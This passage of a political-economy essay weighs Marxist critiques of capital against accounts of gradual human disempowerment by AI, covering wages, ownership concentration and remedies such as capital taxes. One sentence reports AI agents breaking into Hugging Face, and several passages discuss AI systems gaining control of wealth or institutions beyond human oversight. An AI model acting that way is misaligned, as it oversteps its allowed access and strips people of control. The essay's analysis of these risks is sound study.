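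A Marxist would also recognise Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition. They quote a 2024 paper by MacInnes and others on rivalry between states, which argues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Postone and Mau make a similar point about firms in their writing on impersonal domination. The prediction that unions will lose leverage once employers can use AI assumes, as labour organisers have long said, that workers have power because they can stop work.

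Marx and the disempowerment accounts seem to differ on what being needed does to people. For Marx, capital exploits workers because it needs their labour to make a profit. In the disempowerment accounts, being needed protects people. Both can be true. A cotton mill owner who needed spinners had a reason to keep them at work for twelve hours a day, but also a reason to fear a strike. If machines had done all the spinning, both the exploitation and the workers' leverage would have ended. The economist Joan Robinson wrote in 1962 that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared to the misery of not being exploited at all. She was thinking of people without enough work in poor countries, but her remark fits fairly well the danger these accounts describe for almost everyone.

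### Whose power is lost?

A critic who thinks working for someone else's profit is a form of domination can't accept that today's institutions are "fairly aligned". If disempowerment is measured against the present, preventing it could mean keeping things as they are.

Writing about "humans" as one group also hides differences in power among them. Suppose that one person in a country of a million came to own every machine and command the army. Humans would still control the economy and the state, but the other 999,999 people would have lost their influence over both. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what human disempowerment means and what would have to be true for AI to bring it about by gaining power. How the term is defined affects what the evidence shows. Kulveit and colleagues point to consumers' 70 percent share of American GDP as a sign that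 human wants drive the economy, but that figure doesn't show how the spending is divided between rich and poor.

They also blame incentives more than owners, stressing that people and institutions could produce the whole disaster by following their local incentives. A critic will reply that those incentives depend partly on who owns the institution. A private hospital gains by replacing nurses with software because its owners keep the savings, so a hospital with different owners might face less pressure to do it.

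The critic's last objection is that Kulveit and colleagues place the decisive loss in the future. They reason that even the worst institutions in history relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. But slavery in the Americas lasted more than three centuries. Slaveholders could meet enough of those needs to keep people working, and it took revolts, wars and legislation to end the system.

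The Greek economist and former finance minister Yanis Varoufakis dates the loss to the present. He thinks a few companies own what he calls cloud capital, a network of digital systems that "trains us to train it to control us". In his view, most people already work for it unpaid whenever they go online, and he says there is no going back to capitalism. His remedy is nonetheless an old Marxist one. In *Who needs Marx in 2025* (Varoufakis, 2025), he supports unions that fight for higher wages but calls fair wages a fantasy, and he wants to end the separation between people who work without owning and people who own without working.

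James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, that talk about future AI helps the companies that own the technology. He says it turns questions about corporate accountability and lost jobs into abstract puzzles and lets the companies pose as humanity's guardians. Handheld devices direct the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers and monitor their bathroom breaks. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, spend their days looking at violence and child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it out. O'Sullivan concludes that while people debate imaginary minds, "we neglect the alignment of present institutions".

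This fits Bostrom's paperclip machine better than it fits gradual disempowerment, which is mainly about institutions. O'Sullivan's evidence that one worry crowds out the other is also mixed. He says a 2023 US executive order put its strongest duties on the developers of very large models. But he acknowledges that the order also mentioned civil rights, competition and labour, and that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. Better evidence would be a case where a legislature dropped a protection for workers because it was spending its time on superintelligence. He also treats loss of control as hypothetical, which was easier in December 2025 than after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

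Kulveit and colleagues could answer most of these complaints from their own text. In a footnote, they decline to say whether present institutions are just. They acknowledge that states and markets have produced abhorrent results, including genocide. They also write that the debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and that one must "also" consider power passing to the AI systems themselves. A critic of capital can take both dangers seriously.

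But the reply doesn't settle how people should spend their time. A union that can fund only one campaign has to choose between rules for today's warehouse software and limits on what AI may do in government ten years from now.

### Two critics who take AI seriously

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the left makes the opposite mistake from the one O'Sullivan describes. His cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), takes the risk of extinction seriously. When left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, Lovely answers that this is "not exactly reassuring". He thinks people who believe a ruthless optimizer runs the economy should be the first to worry about building a more capable one. He adds that an obedient AI able to do any job would be the worker capitalists dream of, since it would need no wages and could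 never join a union. In his view, socialists who won't think about future AI give up their say in what happens to it.

A reader objected that the drive to build dangerous technology isn't unique to capitalism. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States did. It didn't handle the results more safely, as the Chernobyl explosion showed. China's government also pushes hard for progress in AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in an interview with Lovely.

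Lovely replied that the leading AI developers are all corporations, as one should expect. A company that cuts its labour costs can become much more profitable and leave the rest of society to bear the risk. A government might gain growth and military strength from AI, but it also has to think about stability and popular support. This is a reasonable account of why companies lead, but it assumes that governments need popular support, and AI could weaken that need.

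In an interview for the radio programme This Is Hell!, Lovely said that if AI does most of the work, what happens to the surplus becomes a political question. OpenAI had capped investors' profits and said that its nonprofit would share any returns above the cap with the world. Lovely rightly pointed out that nothing ensured this would happen, and OpenAI later removed the cap.

Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, goes furthest in joining the two kinds of argument. He is a lawyer representing plaintiffs in several AI lawsuits, so he is not a neutral observer. He thinks AI could destroy liberal democracy by working exactly as its makers intend. He compares it to the mechanical tomato harvester, developed in California in the 1950s, which worked very well but which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s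 to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared.

Butterick places AI in an older trend of wages lagging behind productivity. According to figures he cites, American productivity has risen by 74 percent since 1973 and wages by only 9 percent. Economists dispute the size of this gap, which depends on the workers and price index chosen. But if the trend is real, disempowerment began half a century ago and AI will only speed it up.

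Butterick expects AI companies to keep people content with "goodies", which might include food, health care and free films. People would then side with the companies in any conflict with the government. They would also have less legal protection, because a company could cut off someone who insulted it, while the First Amendment prevents the government from denying an American unemployment benefits for insulting it. Butterick compares this arrangement to nineteenth-century company towns. His forecast depends on a guess that the companies would rather give things away than pay higher taxes.

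### Do owners keep control?

Critics of capital usually assume that its owners gain the most. In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel expect owners to end up with almost everything. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn better returns.

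They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. People have only two hands, so a third hammer adds little. Suppose all the owners together have $1,000 of capital that earns 10 percent, or $100 a year, and they double it to $2,000. If there are too few people to run the new machines, the return might fall to 4 percent. The owners would then earn only $80, and wages would rise because employers would compete for workers. If the machines can run themselves, the return might fall only to 9 percent, and the owners would earn $180.

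A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports the first picture, at least for the United States. With full automation, the second would apply, and the owners' share of all income would approach 100 percent. Trammell and Patel don't say when this will happen.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 42 percent of Americans own no shares at all. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone then saved and earned at the same rates. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

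But people don't save at the same rate. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests nine tenths of what it earns, so its fortune grows by 9 percent a year. The other reinvests half and grows by 5 percent. The first family is 6.5 times as rich as the second after fifty years, and 42 times as rich after a hundred. In the past, new entrepreneurs often overtook old families. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop, because the entrepreneurs will be AI systems, which their owners can leave to their children.

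In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the idea that humanity could live comfortably as a rentier class, contributing little while AI does the work. As Kulveit and colleagues report, his example is the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

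A group can lose power this way while getting richer. Suppose landowners hold 90 percent of a country's wealth and industrialists hold the other 10 percent. If the landowners' wealth grows by 1 percent a year and the industrialists' by 3 percent, then after 150 years the landowners are more than four times as rich as they were but hold less than a third of the total.

Trammell and Patel assume that people will own the AI systems that act as entrepreneurs, whereas the landowners did not own the industrialists who overtook them. AI systems could overtake their owners in the same way only if they held wealth of their own or managed their owners' wealth in ways nobody could check. The two predictions therefore differ more on property law and oversight than on economics.

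In an online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, a co-author remarked that shareholders, and even many chief executives, have little idea what is going on in their companies. One reader agreed, but said that companies still mostly serve their shareholders' interests, and he expected the same of companies run by AI. He thought power was much more likely to end up with a few people. He also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of serving AI. The co-author expected that the first safeguard to weaken would be the rule against giving AI systems strong rights of their own.

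The record of today's companies is less reassuring than it seems. Shareholders can know little about a company because auditors, large investors and possible buyers watch it for them. If software ran the company and did all those jobs too, shareholders would be relying on it to report its own mistakes. People can also own most of a company without controlling it, as Meta's shareholders found when their votes could not stop Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. But the control they lacked was held by another person, which supports the view that power would stay in human hands.

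Other critics have examined Trammell and Patel's assumptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. Trammell and Patel have to assume that courts will go on enforcing the property rights of people who contribute nothing, since otherwise the heirs in their scenario would not keep everything. The economist Brian Albrecht separates their claim about labour's share from their claim that only a worldwide capital tax could contain inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, also points out that such scenarios involve many separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out, which can make a large difference. For example, a $100 machine that earns $30 a year but lasts only four years costs $25 a year to replace, leaving its owner $5 a year.

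Many owners could also lose even if owners as a group gain. Butterick imagines a large law firm that replaces its lawyers with AI. Its rivals do the same, so clients can get equally good work anywhere and fees collapse. The AI company may then sell to the clients directly. He calls AI a poisoned chalice for such firms because it lowers their costs but also lets others copy their work cheaply.

The effect on critiques of capital depends on which prediction comes true. Cordelli distinguishes three kinds of critique: that capitalism distributes wealth unjustly, that it exploits workers by taking part of the value they produce, and that owners dominate people who have no property, because those people must work for them to live.

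If Trammell and Patel are right, the complaint about distribution will be stronger than ever. The complaint about exploitation will no longer apply, since nobody's labour will produce the profit. The complaint about domination will change, because owners will no longer need to make anyone work, but people without property will still depend on them and have less to bargain with. If Millidge is right, former owners will be as powerless as everyone else, and blaming them will achieve little. A critic could still argue that competition for profit caused everyone's loss of power.

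### Four remedies

The accounts differ in what they predict and in what they would do about it:

| | Workers | Owners | States | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Lose pay and leverage | May prosper at first, then could lose control to AI | Stop depending on citizens | Human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI owning assets |
| Trammell and Patel | Earn almost none of the national income | The biggest savers and their heirs own nearly everything | Poor countries mostly stop catching up with rich ones | A worldwide progressive tax on capital |
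| Butterick | Lose jobs and rely on AI companies for necessities | AI companies gain and many other firms lose | Lose functions and loyalty to AI companies | Taxes on AI companies, organised labour |
| O'Sullivan | Suffer now under software that manages them | A few companies escape democratic control | Spend their effort on hypothetical risks | Public or cooperative computing, a say for workers and citizens |
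| Varoufakis | Become like automata | Control people through cloud capital | Can't sustain social democracy | An end to the split between owners and workers |

Antitrust law, which limits how much of a market one company can control, is the most familiar option. *Data owning democracy or digital socialism* (2022) describes efforts on both sides of the Atlantic to stop large technology companies from buying up their competitors. Splitting an AI company into five would help with Butterick's worry, because people could leave a company that treated them badly. But if competition causes disempowerment, the split could speed it up, since five rivals would each have more reason to cut staff quickly than a single company would.

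Changing ownership goes further. One reason to do so, according to an essay from Loyola University Chicago, is that AI models learn from books, software and discussions that countless people produced, while private companies own the systems and set the price. O'Sullivan wants some computing power to be publicly or cooperatively owned.

Ownership can affect which jobs survive. Suppose a firm takes in $10 million a year, spends $3 million on materials, and pays 100 workers $60,000 each. A machine that costs $2 million a year could replace 90 of them. Outside investors would buy it because it saves $5.4 million in wages. If the workers own the firm, they share $7 million a year now and would share only $5 million with the machine. They would refuse it unless the 90 could earn a total of at least $2 million a year elsewhere, or about $22,000 each.

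But the workers' firm still has competitors. A rival with the machine has costs of only $5.6 million. If the rival cuts its prices by 40 percent and the workers' firm has to match them, the firm takes in $6 million. The workers keep their jobs, but each gets $30,000 instead of $70,000. Worker ownership of one firm therefore gives limited protection, as a critic who blames the market as a whole would have expected.

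Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, which addresses Millidge's fear directly. The restriction would do nothing about a few human dynasties owning all the AI. It might also be easy to evade, because assets don't always have human owners. A Dutch foundation has no shareholders, and one such foundation owns the company that runs most of IKEA's shops. If a foundation's board followed an AI system's advice on everything, the system would control the foundation's wealth without owning any of it.

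The remaining option is to tax AI companies or their owners and share out the money. In the example of the two families, a yearly tax of about 3.7 percent on the faster-growing fortune would stop the gap from widening, as long as the family didn't change its saving or move its money abroad. Trammell and Patel want the tax to be global because owners could otherwise move their money abroad. Governments may need new taxes anyway. The US government got 84 percent of its revenue from income and payroll taxes in 2023, according to Butterick, and much of that came from people's pay.

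Kulveit and colleagues support taxes on AI revenue but warn that such taxes shift a burden onto the state. People would gain an income but lose one of their main ways of making the government listen, since it would no longer need their taxes. On culture, the paper similarly warns that a state with the power to protect people from harmful AI content could also decide what they are allowed to hear.

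Alaska, which has no state income tax, is a small test of this warning. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built up with oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a large deficit, cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised to restore it, but the legislature continued to pay less than the old formula provided for. So the warning is realistic even in a democracy that still needs people's work, though Alaskans kept receiving a dividend.

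The same warning applies to private property. Shares have value only while courts enforce the owner's rights, and a government that needed nobody could seize shares as easily as it could stop a payment. Rich heirs, members of a workers' cooperative and people living on a public dividend would all rely on the state. The shifted burden is therefore an argument for making incomes hard to take away, not for leaving wealth with its present owners. One governor's veto halved Alaska's dividend, whereas a government trying to take shares from a million separate accounts would probably have to defeat many owners in court.

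Timing matters for all four remedies. Butterick thinks AI companies still need people more than people need them, which gives workers and voters bargaining power now. If they accept only a promise of future income, they may have no way to enforce it later, much like the workers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model who could threaten a revolt only once in ten years.

Hollywood's screenwriters used this kind of leverage in 2023, when they went on strike for 148 days. The studios agreed that AI could not count as a writer and that no company could force writers to use it. The contract lasted three years, so the writers had to bargain again in 2026, when AI could do more of their work.
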